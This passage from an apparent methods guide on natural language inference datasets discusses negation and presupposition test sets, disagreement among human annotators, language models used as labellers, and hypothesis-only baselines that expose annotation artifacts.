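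The failure does not seem to be due to a shortage of negation in SNLI's training data, which has just 38 items with a negation in both sentences. Adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such items, changed almost nothing. Training on some of MoNLI's negated items helped, and BERT then scored 90% on other negated items whose swapped words were not in that training. A version of BERT without pretraining reached 62%, which Geiger and colleagues take as a sign that some cues remained in the dataset despite its careful design.

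A model could also have reached 90% by learning to reverse its answer every time, because every item in the extra training contained a "not" that reversed the label. Testing this requires sentences with a negation that doesn't reverse the label. ScoNe provides them by extending each of MoNLI's 1,202 negated items to six conditions. The table gives results from She and colleagues for two models. DeBERTa had trained on general NLI data plus MoNLI, while InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answered from a prompt with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

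| Condition | Label for the horse and racehorse pair | DeBERTa | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negation | neutral | 96% | 99% |
| One negation, not applying to the fall | neutral | 88% | 97% |
| Two negations, neither applying | neutral | 100% | 98% |
| Two negations, both applying | neutral | 9% | 89% |
| One negation, applying | entailment | 100% | 69% |
| Two negations, one applying | entailment | 100% | 43% |
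| Average | | 82% | 82% |

Both models average 82%, but reporting only that figure would hide their nearly opposite weaknesses. DeBERTa learned to reverse its answer when a negation applies to the swapped word, and could mostly tell when one doesn't, but it had not learned that two negations cancel out. InstructGPT did worst where ignoring negation gives the wrong answer.

InstructGPT's low scores were also partly due to the task format. When She et al. had it finish short stories whose sensible ending depended on a negation, 95% of its endings made sense. DeBERTa reached 100% in all six conditions after training on ScoNe. Both models are now old, and their scores are mainly useful for showing what the six conditions can distinguish.

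### Sentences from real text

MoNLI and ScoNe begin with real captions, but their sentences are short and have no context. In *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) looked for presuppositions in a large collection of American English. Their program searched for ten types of trigger by grammatical structure or from word lists, and saved each match with the two sentences before it. It returned 2,482 passages. Six of the researchers, all with graduate training in linguistics, read them and kept 1,279 (51.5%).

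They rejected some passages because the program had parsed them incorrectly. "It is a multi-purpose bread that should be part of any culinary repertoire" looks like the construction in "It is Sandra who disliked Veronica", but "it" refers to the bread. Others made no sense when negated. For example, a dog can't have uncovered the bone if it didn't start digging. They also left out conditionals and lightly edited about 13% of the passages they kept.

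Each passage had a version with the opposite polarity, usually made by adding "not", and a sentence stating its presupposition. Five crowd workers rated how likely that sentence was to be true, and their ratings determined the label. Most labels were entailment, with or without the negation.

A model could do well by answering entailment whenever the two sentences share many words, a shortcut that the HANS dataset had already documented. Parrish and colleagues therefore altered 200 hypotheses, 20 per trigger type, so that they no longer followed from their premises. For the premise "Women from both sides of town formed a mothers group", they changed the hypothesis "There are two sides of town" to "There are three sides of town". All the models did worse on the altered items. The drop was large for the two simplest models and much smaller for RoBERTa and DeBERTa, so word overlap probably explains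 little of what RoBERTa and DeBERTa got right.

RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored about 90% on both the plain and the negated versions of items where people accepted the presupposition with or without the negation. In other items, the negation cancelled the inference, and people no longer accepted the hypothesis. The models scored 81–82% on the plain versions of these items but only about 32% on the negated ones, where they often still answered entailment.

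The 32% score also covers items with no presupposition to cancel, because NOPE includes verbs such as "say" and "think", which don't normally presuppose what follows them. "Travelers say Brown's case is unique" may lead a reader to believe that it is, but "Travelers don't say Brown's case is unique" gives no reason to. Negation changed the label from entailment in 63% of the items with verbs of this general kind, compared with 21% for the next most affected trigger. Many of the errors behind the 32% are therefore ordinary mistakes about negation. A dataset maker who wants to measure cancellation should score those verbs separately.

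### What the word "exactly" did to IMPPRES

NOPE and IMPPRES share several triggers, so Parrish and colleagues ran the same models on both. The models scored very low on IMPPRES items with "both" and "all six", but close to 100% on similar items in NOPE. The likely cause is the word "exactly" in the IMPPRES hypotheses, which NOPE's hypotheses leave out. For example, IMPPRES treats "Exactly two flowers bloomed" as following from "Both flowers that bloomed died". The models mostly answered neutral when a hypothesis contained "exactly".

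In a footnote, Jeretič and colleagues guess that MultiNLI's crowd workers used "exactly" mainly in neutral hypotheses, which would have taught models to associate the word with the neutral label. In IMPPRES, the hypotheses for three of the eight triggers contain "exactly", so BERT's apparent inability to handle presuppositions about numbers may have little to do with presupposition.

The comparison is inconclusive because the sentences in the two sets also differ in other ways, and Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that people might answer "neutral" too. A cleaner test would pair the same premises with both "two flowers bloomed" and "exactly two flowers bloomed", and give both versions to people as well as models.

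They also found mistakes in IMPPRES. One label marks "Gary did get a job" as entailing that Gary is unemployed. Reading a handful of the generated pairs for each trigger would probably have caught this. The models scored near 100% on IMPPRES items like "Sue learned why Candice testified" but noticeably lower on natural sentences of that type, where context sometimes cancels the presupposition. That difference reflects a limitation of the templates, whose sentences have no context.

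### Controlled sets from 2025 and 2026

Newer presupposition sets have concentrated on conditionals, which IMPPRES covers only with a fixed "If …, it's OK" frame. When the trigger is in the second half of a conditional, whether the whole sentence keeps the presupposition depends on the first half. "If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party" doesn't presuppose that Guy has a daughter, but "If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up" suggests that John has a sister. In *Let's CONFER*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) built 18,000 pairs from five types of such conditionals. GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences from linguists' templates, and a linguist checked them.

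GPT-4o, the best model tested, scored 64% without examples and 66% with them. It was particularly weak on sentences like the one about John's sister, where the label is entailment. But the instructions in the prompt were to answer entailment only if the hypothesis must always be true. Under standard formal theories, the sentence presupposes only that if John flies to Toronto, he has a sister. A model that answered neutral may have been following the instructions, so the 64% partly reflects a mismatch between the prompt and the labels.

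*Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives about 8,500 pairs both a human label and a theory label. All 900 original pairs have the human label entailment and the theory label neutral. RoBERTa and DeBERTa matched the human labels on 100% of these pairs and the theory labels on 0%, the same scores a model would get by always answering "entailment". The altered items are more informative. When "his wetsuit" is changed to "his garment", it no longer follows that Matt has a wetsuit, and on changes like this the models were right only 24–52% of the time. The study tested only small models.

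Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, tested GPT-5 on 90 conditionals. First they had 30 people rate how likely someone is to own, say, a wetsuit, given different facts about that person. This confirmed that "is a scuba diver" was relevant and "likes coffee" wasn't. Then 120 other people and four models rated how likely each sentence's presupposition was to be true. GPT-5's ratings did not correlate significantly with the human ones. It rated the presupposition 6 out of 7 both for the scuba diver who will bring his wetsuit and for the coffee drinker who will bring hers.

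Whether that counts against GPT-5 depends on whether the theory or the human ratings define the right answer. The theory behind the items predicts that when the first half is irrelevant, listeners conclude outright that the person owns a wetsuit. When the sentences came without context, GPT-5's average rating was higher for irrelevant first halves (6.5) than for relevant ones (5.8). The human participants rated the irrelevant ones lower.

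A revealing control for implicature is to remove the sentence that is supposed to carry the inference. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) uses 271 implicatures, including 46 with "some" from recorded phone conversations. In one, a speaker says that some places "nail them for tax", which suggests that not all places do. Several models did as well as people on these items, but Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 100% even when the prompt left out what the speaker had said. A statement like "not all places do" is a safe guess on almost any topic, and the implied statement was always the right answer in this test.

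The results were lower for implicatures that depend on the conversation. In short written dialogues, the best model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned on, scored 81%, compared with 91% for people. On 50 implicatures from real conversations, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60%, compared with 78% for people. The comparison with people is approximate because people gave ratings, which counted as right if they were above that person's own average, while the models chose between true and false.

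Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also added a follow-up remark to each item. On the real conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its answer 96% of the time when the remark was irrelevant. It adjusted correctly only 32% of the time when the remark cancelled the implicature, and 32% when the remark strengthened it. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on irrelevant remarks, so the 96% means little on its own. The figure for strengthening is probably too low, because the researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence from ten answers per item, and no remark could raise that estimate if all ten were already "true".

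Scales other than "some" and "all" need more caution, because people readily infer "not all" from "some" but much less readily infer "not hot" from "warm". Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore used 60 word pairs with 100 sentences each. Giving every scale the same pragmatic label, as IMPPRES does, counts some humanlike answers as errors. Cho tested only the older Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models, and scores varied greatly with how the question was asked. Some Qwen2 models scored close to 100% when choosing between two interpretations, but the pragmatic one was always option 1, so a preference for the first option would also produce high scores.

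### Combining control with natural sentences

The main advantage of templates is that the maker knows why each label is right and can include every condition. The main drawback is that one bad choice affects everything built from the template, as "exactly" did. A large number of pairs doesn't help much, because a hundred paradigms from one template are closer to one test repeated with different nouns than to a hundred separate tests.

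Natural sentences vary more and show how context affects an inference. They also take more work, since people have to read and label each one. They are less natural than the name suggests, because researchers choose the passages, edit them and write the hypotheses. NOPE dropped nearly half of its passages, many because they didn't fit the design.

A maker doesn't have to choose between the two. For a set on possessives, one workable plan is:

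1. Write several templates with all 19 pairs from the presupposition table, and read a sample from each template before generating the rest.
2. Collect passages with possessives from real text. For each one, write a negated version and a question, as well as the three kinds of hypothesis and the control. A sentence like "My sister's car broke down on the way" would get the hypotheses "The speaker's sister has a car", "The speaker's sister doesn't have a car" and "The speaker's brother has a car", and the control "The car broke down".
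3. Use the same wording for hypotheses in both parts. If a word such as "exactly" seems risky, include versions with and without it.
4. Make sure that no single answer is right for most of the items in any part of the set. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) does this by including questions without negation whose answer is yes and others whose answer is no, before testing negated forms.
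5. Report each condition separately for the template part and the natural part.

Suppose a model scores 95% on the template targets and 65% on the natural ones. If it also does poorly on the natural controls, it probably has trouble with longer sentences in general. If it passes those controls, the context is a more likely cause, and the dataset's maker can check by removing the surrounding text and testing the model again. People would have to relabel the shortened items, because removing the context can change the right answer.

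## Using human judgements to support the labels

A dataset's labels can come from its design or from human judgements. In IMPPRES, a theory of the phenomenon determines both label columns before anyone reads the items. SNLI instead has readers judge the finished items and combines their answers.

Design labels and readers' labels support different claims. A model that matches the design labels follows the theory, whether or not ordinary readers do, while one that matches readers' labels gives the answers those readers gave under their instructions, whatever inference they made. Claiming that a model handles presupposition the way people do requires both a theory to identify the inference in each item and readers' judgements to confirm that people draw it.

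Readers don't always confirm the label that a dataset's design assigns. According to standard accounts, "The survivors managed to scramble out" presupposes that scrambling out would take effort. When Parrish and colleagues asked people about sentences like this in NOPE, their collection of presuppositions from real text, many didn't fully accept the presupposition. For "managed to" and similar verbs, the readers' label stayed the same when the sentence was negated in only 70% of items, compared with 95% for "both" and "all three". A label assigned by design is therefore much more reliable for "both" than for "managed to".

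Researchers have long disagreed about how far the theory should decide the labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, trace this disagreement to the RTE challenges. Zaenen and colleagues wanted a precise definition that limited the use of world knowledge and separated entailments from implicatures. Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained readers, because models ought to learn the inferences people make in practice. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski side with Manning, as do most makers of large datasets. But Zaenen's position seems to fit better when a dataset names one phenomenon, because a reader's natural answer can come from any mixture of inferences.

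### How NOPE turned ratings into labels

Parrish and colleagues used a fairly careful procedure that other makers could copy:

1. They gave 150 crowd workers a ten-item test and accepted the 107 who passed.
2. Five workers rated each item on a slider from 0 ("impossible") to 100 ("certain"). The instructions asked how likely the statement was to be true, given the text and the worker's background knowledge.
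3. Each batch also contained five filler items from MultiNLI with known labels. The researchers excluded 15 people who got fewer than 70% of these right.
4. For each participant, a program found the rating that best separated entailment fillers from neutral ones, and another that separated neutral from contradiction. One person rates few fillers, so the program used everybody's ratings but gave the participant's own 50 times the weight. On average, the thresholds were 93.5 and 5.4.
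5. Each rating then became a label, and the majority of the five decided the item. The 5.1% of items without a majority were left out.

With the average thresholds, ratings of 99, 97, 95, 90 and 60 become three entailments and two neutrals, so the item's label is entailment. If the 95 had been a 93, the label would be neutral. Fitting the thresholds to each person helps because some people rarely move a slider to the end.

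| Dataset | All readers agree | Individual labels that match the majority | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 58.3% | 89.0% | 2.0% |
| MultiNLI | 58.2% | 88.7% | 1.8% |
| Adversarial NLI | 41.6% | 81.7% | 13.0% |
| NOPE | 38.7% | 81.5% | 5.1% |

Parrish and colleagues consider NOPE's agreement comparable to that of Adversarial NLI, which also has many difficult items. The comparison is rough. Converting ratings to labels adds some disagreement, because two readers who chose 93 and 94 can end up with different labels. But most NOPE labels are entailment, so readers would often agree by chance. Anyone who makes a dataset with such uneven labels should also report a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

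### Disagreement that more readers don't resolve

If readers disagreed only because they were careless, collecting more labels would reveal the right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by asking 50 people to rate each pair on a slider, using 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

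For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, which is what one right answer plus random error should produce, and the second could have several peaks. Most pairs needed one peak, but in 20% of them a second peak had more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, the one with several peaks usually predicted the ten unseen ratings better, so the second group of readers wasn't an accident of the sample. In one of these pairs, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

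More context didn't reduce disagreement either. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters a pair of related words on their own, then in sentences, then with a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain part of the increase. Their measure of separate groups of raters rose from words to sentences, but not significantly from sentences to paragraphs.

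Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 items from SNLI and MultiNLI whose original label had received only three of five votes. The new majority label differed from the original on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. These items make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, and the true shares are probably higher because nobody relabelled the other items.

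Some of the changes were large. Three of the original five readers had said that a woman "wearing headphones" is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new readers chose neutral. Other items kept their old label with little support. The new readers split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", and the recorded majority label is still entailment.

When readers are closely split on an item, even 100 labels aren't enough to establish the majority label reliably. Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 people label a sample of the items, and the two groups' majority labels matched on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MultiNLI items.

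When disagreement can be legitimate, low agreement doesn't show that workers were careless. Nie and colleagues instead checked their workers with items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed. About 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five such items. One in ten of the later items was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose score on these fell below 75%.

A dataset maker can't yet predict from the wording which items will divide readers, and so has to ask people. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) tagged negation, quantifiers and monotonicity in ChaosNLI and found that these features explained no more than about 5% of the variation in disagreement. The link could be stronger in ordinary data, because ChaosNLI contains only items with low agreement to begin with.

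### Ten readers and one label

Suppose ten readers label an invented item with the premise "Some of the guests had left by midnight" and the hypothesis "Some of the guests were still there at midnight". Six answer entailment, because "some" suggests "not all". The other four answer neutral, because the guests could all have left.

The majority label is entailment, and the dataset would record the same label if all ten readers had agreed. But this label depends heavily on which readers were asked. A typical dataset has five readers per item, and 66 of the 252 possible groups of five from these ten (26%) would give a neutral majority.

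A better record for this item would read "entailment 6, neutral 4, contradiction 0; all four neutral readers wrote that everyone might have left". This shows both the split and what caused it. Ten readers are enough to reveal that an item is disputed, but too few to measure how disputed it is, since six out of ten is compatible with anything from about 31% to 83% of all similar readers choosing entailment.

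### Separating errors from variation

Some minority labels are mistakes. To identify them, *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) asked four annotators to give one or more labels to each of 500 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI and to explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if every annotator who gave it later rejected their own explanation for it.

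In one item, the premise is that newspapers might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents each for preprints, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, apparently after misreading the price as five dollars, and withdrew the label in the second round.

The first round produced 878 different combinations of item and label. In the second, annotators reconsidered their own labels, which removed 129 combinations as errors and left 749, or 1.5 labels per item. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 when a label instead needed approval from at least two of the other three annotators. Some of this rise is automatic, because removing rejected labels makes the remaining ones agree more. The more informative result is that many items still had several labels after annotators had reconsidered their own.

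The definition of an error is also debatable. For the newspaper item, another annotator chose contradiction and later withdrew it, so the label counts as an error, even though two of the other annotators thought the explanation made sense. But if an annotator repeats a misreading a month later, the mistake counts as legitimate variation. Requiring approval from other annotators would catch some of these mistakes but could also remove a sound minority reading. A dataset maker could record both the annotator's own judgement and the others' judgements, then recheck the labels where they conflict.

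The procedure took each annotator about 41 hours. For a larger dataset, it would be reasonable to use the procedure only on items that received more than one label in the first round. This restriction would miss mistakes that everyone makes, such as overlooking a small change. In NOPE, for example, a reader gave a rating of 100 to a hypothesis in which "John Doe and Jim Miller" had become "Jim Doe and John Miller".

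### How the instructions change the answer

In a small experiment reported in *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues gave the same 100 pairs to three teams of three graduate students. One team had SNLI's guidelines, one had improved guidelines that covered matters such as whether two phrases refer to the same person, and one had only brief definitions of the labels. The teams' agreement scores, in that order, were 72.1, 76.7 and 50.8 on pairs the researchers had expected to be clear, and 51.9, 52.5 and 38.9 on pairs they had expected to be controversial.

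The team without guidelines agreed least but found the task easiest, with an average difficulty rating of 1.5 out of 5, compared with about 2 for the others. Kalouli and colleagues conclude that the argument for natural, unguided annotation can't be justified. Each team had only three people, so the differences could partly be due to who was in each one. Still, annotators' confidence is a poor sign that they understand the task in the same way.

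For implicature, the instructions can decide the label outright. The item about the guests has at least three reasonable versions of the question:

| Question | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Must the second sentence be true whenever the first one is? | Neutral, because all the guests might have left |
| Would someone who says the first sentence normally mean that the second is true as well? | Entailment |
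| How likely is it that the second sentence is true? | A high rating, which becomes entailment or neutral depending on the threshold |

The first question is about the logical reading and the second is about the pragmatic one, and both answers are right. For the third, readers can use either reading. A reader who draws the implicature but allows for exceptions might choose 90, which NOPE's average threshold would convert to a neutral label.

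Published instructions often don't specify whether workers should count what a speaker merely suggests. ChaosNLI's workers had to decide whether a statement was "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, and to choose the best category if they felt uncertain. "Definitely" points towards the logical reading, but the instructions didn't make that explicit. They also warned that a program would estimate the workers' accuracy, which may have encouraged some workers to guess the expected answer instead of giving their own.

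The wording of the hypothesis also affects people's judgements. Parrish and colleagues found that people rated "There are exactly two men" as very improbable even when the premise was about "both men", perhaps because they were thinking of all the men in the world. Adding "in the room" to both sentences solved the problem. A dataset maker can find such cases with little effort by testing a few dozen items and asking readers to explain their answers.

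### Dropping, splitting or keeping the distribution

Once the obvious errors are gone, a maker has three options for an item that still divides readers.

Dropping an item that readers disagree on is the simplest option, and it makes sense if the cause of the disagreement has nothing to do with the phenomenon, such as an unclear pronoun. But if readers disagree on the items where context weakens a presupposition, dropping them leaves a set of easy cases. The dataset's makers should report how many items they dropped from each condition, and limit any claims to inferences that readers agree on.

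Splitting an item works when the dataset maker can name the cause of the disagreement. The item about the guests could become two items, one with the premise "Some, but not all, of the guests had left" and one with "Some, and possibly all, of the guests had left". These have clear labels, but they no longer test the implicature, because the premise now states what the reader had to infer. To keep testing it, the maker has to keep the original sentence, ask for separate labels under the logical and pragmatic readings, and store both, as IMPPRES does.

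The third option is to keep all the answers and score a model against their distribution. Nie and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance for this. If p is the readers' distribution, q is the model's, and m is the average of the two, the distance is

√(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p log₂(p/m).

The sum runs over the three labels, and the distance ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For the item about the guests, p is 60% entailment and 40% neutral. A model that gives entailment 100% is right by the majority label but has a distance of 0.49, while a model that gives entailment 45% and neutral 55% is wrong by the majority label but has a distance of only 0.13.

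The distance between the judgements of two groups of people gives a target for this score. On the SNLI items in ChaosNLI, that distance averaged 0.06 for groups of 100 people, compared with 0.22 for the best model from 2020.

Scoring against the distribution of human judgements can be unfair. A model that consistently applies the logical reading behaves like a sensible individual reader, but it would score poorly because it doesn't reproduce the mix of opinions. For implicature, two sets of labels are usually more informative. The distribution is more useful when readers differ over vague words or background assumptions and no instruction would resolve the disagreement.

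Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical test to help dataset makers choose between a single label and annotators' separate answers. If disagreement comes mainly from certain items being hard for everyone, a single label is defensible, and the maker should clarify those items. If particular annotators consistently differ, the maker should keep the separate answers. They applied the test to the second round of VariErr and concluded that consistent differences between annotators describe its disagreement better than item difficulty does.

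The numbers are less decisive than that. In Chew and colleagues' model, the standard deviation was 1.08 between judges and 0.97 between items, and there were only four judges. They also point out that two annotators may agree consistently because they share a bad habit, such as relying on word overlap.

### Language models as annotators

Language models could make all this much cheaper, but results so far are mixed. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) repeated the two rounds of VariErr with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The models could leave an unreasonable label unexplained, but three of them justified all three labels for every item, compared with an average of 1.76 labels for people. A persuasive explanation from a model is therefore weak evidence that a label is plausible.

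The models then scored their own explanations, which removed some of the excess. Zuo and colleagues also ranked the labels by these scores and checked the 100 most doubtful against the errors that people had identified. The best setup found 31 errors, compared with about 15 for random guessing. In the original VariErr study, GPT-4 found 46 when it could read the human explanations, almost as many as the 47 found using the other annotators' judgements. GPT-4 did worse than those judgements over the full ranking.

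Zuo and colleagues also report that removing the errors found by models improved a later model's training more than removing the errors found by people. With BERT, the F1 score was 0.584 with all the labels, 0.550 without the human-identified errors, and between 0.586 and 0.642 without the model-identified ones. But in all of those runs, the predicted distributions were slightly further from the readers' distribution than with all the labels. The target was ChaosNLI's 100 crowd labels, which probably contain some mistakes too, so a closer match doesn't necessarily mean cleaner data.

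Models can also be stricter or looser than people depending on the text. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, compared GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2 with human readers on 30 short texts. The models accepted fewer unstated inferences than people did from descriptions of social situations, but more from brief factual sentences. Correcting for a model's strictness on one kind of text could therefore make the labels worse on another.

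When a model and a reader disagree, the model isn't necessarily wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers text classification more generally, finds that annotators tend to disagree on the same texts. Recent work summarised in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that the spread of models' answers partly matches the spread of human answers, to a degree that varies by model.

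This makes models useful for choosing which items people should read again. A dataset maker could label the items with several models, send those with conflicting labels to extra readers, and add a random sample of the rest to see what the models missed. Using the models' answers as the final labels is riskier, particularly in a test for other language models. If the labelling models and the tested models share a habit, such as treating every "some" as "not all", the test will mark the resulting answers as correct. The NLI studies above used models well behind the best current ones, so anyone planning to rely on a newer model should first compare its labels with human ones on a few hundred items from the dataset.

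## Testing with parts of the input removed

A model can guess a dataset's labels from stray words even when readers agree on every label. The simplest way to check for this is to hide the premise. "Jo has a cat" could be an entailment, a contradiction or neutral, depending on the premise, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than always giving the most common label. If it does better, something in the hypotheses predicts the label.

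A model trained and tested on only part of each item is a partial-input baseline. The usual version keeps only the hypothesis.

### Running the baseline

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps, which look like this for an NLI dataset:

1. Choose the part to keep. This is usually the hypothesis, but running the test on the premise as well takes little extra work.
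2. Delete the other part from every item, in both the training data and the test data.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training items. A model that trained on full items and loses the premise only at test time may do badly just because the input looks unfamiliar.
4. Test the new model on the reduced test items, and compare its accuracy with the majority class, which is the share of test items that have the most common label.

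An accuracy of 60% is a bad sign if three labels are equally common, because always guessing the same label would score only 33%, but it is uninformative if 60% of the items are neutral. Even with 1,000 test items, the sampling error is about 3 points either way. Shuffling the labels across the items and repeating the whole procedure a few times also helps, because it shows what the model scores when there is nothing to learn.

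### Results on SNLI, MultiNLI and eight other datasets

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words, to predict labels from the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test labels right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it got 53.9% and 52.3% right, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

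Gururangan and colleagues trace the cues to shortcuts that crowd workers took. To write an entailed sentence, workers made the premise more general, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a detail, and for a contradiction, they used a negation or wrote that everybody was asleep. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, since their example about two dogs in a field used "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Length is also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral and about half of those with five words or fewer are entailments.

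The same paper divides the test items into "easy" ones, which fastText got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Many later papers report scores on the hard items as a fairer measure, but those items still contain cues. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) tests a baseline that guesses the label from the word overlap between the two sentences. It was more accurate on 285 hard items than on 276 easy ones, so overlap may be a stronger cue in the hard set.

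In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a small neural network on ten datasets. In the table, "judged" means people labelled pairs a program had put together, and "written" means people wrote the hypotheses.

| Dataset | Type | Items | Majority class | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
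| Add-one RTE | judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| MultiNLI | written | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SNLI | written | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |

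The network beat the majority class on six of the ten datasets. On SPR it also beat 80.6%, the best published result for a model that saw both sentences. One SPR hypothesis is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which most people would accept without a premise because judges usually know what they have dismissed. Poliak and colleagues accept that knowledge of the world, unlike statistical accidents in the data, may be a legitimate part of understanding language. But in a dataset built to test one phenomenon, both let a model reach the right label without making the inference.

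The four datasets with no gap are also the four smallest. The network gave nearly every item in them the majority label, perhaps because it had too few examples to learn anything else. A few years later, a stronger model showed a small gap in SICK (60.0% compared with 56.0%). A current language model would probably show one in DPR too, because it could use common sense alone to reject hypotheses such as "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". A finding of no gap therefore applies only to the model tested, and a dataset's maker should repeat the test when much better models appear.

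### Newer datasets

The later SICK result comes from Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Single Sentence Label Leakage in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. They ran RoBERTa and similar models on ten datasets, seven of which Poliak and colleagues hadn't covered. In every dataset, a model given only one sentence from each pair beat the majority-class baseline, by 19 points on average.

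Some of these datasets were attempts to get rid of cues. The most successful was a set of SNLI items that people had edited slightly to change the label. The premise alone still gave an 8-point advantage, and the hypothesis alone gave 5. The advantage was about 15 points for Adversarial NLI and 30 points for a machine-generated version of SNLI that was supposed to be free of such cues.

In the NLI version of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the cues were in the premise. A model given only the premise scored 63.5%, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the majority class. This is a good reason to test the premises as well as the hypotheses.

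Cues can also survive translation. XNLI consists of MultiNLI-style test items that people translated into 14 other languages. A multilingual model trained only on English hypotheses scored 55.0% on the translations, where always guessing the majority class would score 33.3%, so the cues can't be just English spellings. The French translation of a hypothesis with "nobody" in it, for instance, will usually have a word for "nobody" too.

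### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models given the same instructions as crowd workers produce even stronger cues. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had three models write new hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises, then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. It scored 96% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama 2's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

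Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so bad labels don't explain this result. A dataset's labels can pass a careful human check and still be almost entirely predictable from one sentence in each pair.

The main cause seems to be repetition. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, which is over a fifth of them if a third of its roughly 134,000 training pairs are contradictions. Each pair would look fine to a reader checking them one at a time. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, reports that a simple classifier that used only ten words scored above 60% on each of the model-written sets but barely beat the majority class on SNLI.

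Some of the cues came from the prompt, whose example of a neutral hypothesis contained "Someone" and "catch". Both words became signs of a neutral label in Llama's output. All 4,092 counted uses of "Someone" in Llama's training hypotheses were in neutral ones. Anyone who generates items this way should vary the examples in the prompt, or at least check the output for words from them.

GPT-4's hypotheses also seem to contain the same patterns as the crowd workers'. A BERT classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than its 72% on SNLI itself. These models are old, but Blanck and colleagues found that labels can also be predicted from hypotheses alone when the newer Llama 3.3 writes them.

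Better instructions for writing items can reduce cues in the hypotheses. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) compares new items in two styles, one modelled on MultiNLI and one designed to avoid cues. A classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses scored 65.5% on the first style and 41.9% on the second, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI. About 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions contained a negation word, and none of the contradictions in the other style did. The 41.9% score is encouraging, but it may understate the remaining cues because the classifier can only detect those that the new items share with MultiNLI.

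### A worked example with "some" and "all"

For a set built from templates, you can often work out by hand the best score a partial-input model could get. In the 12 IMPPRES pairs for "some" and "all", for example, only the quantifiers ("some", "not all", "all" and "none") affect the label. For each quantifier in its input, the best model predicts the most common label among the pairs that contain that quantifier.

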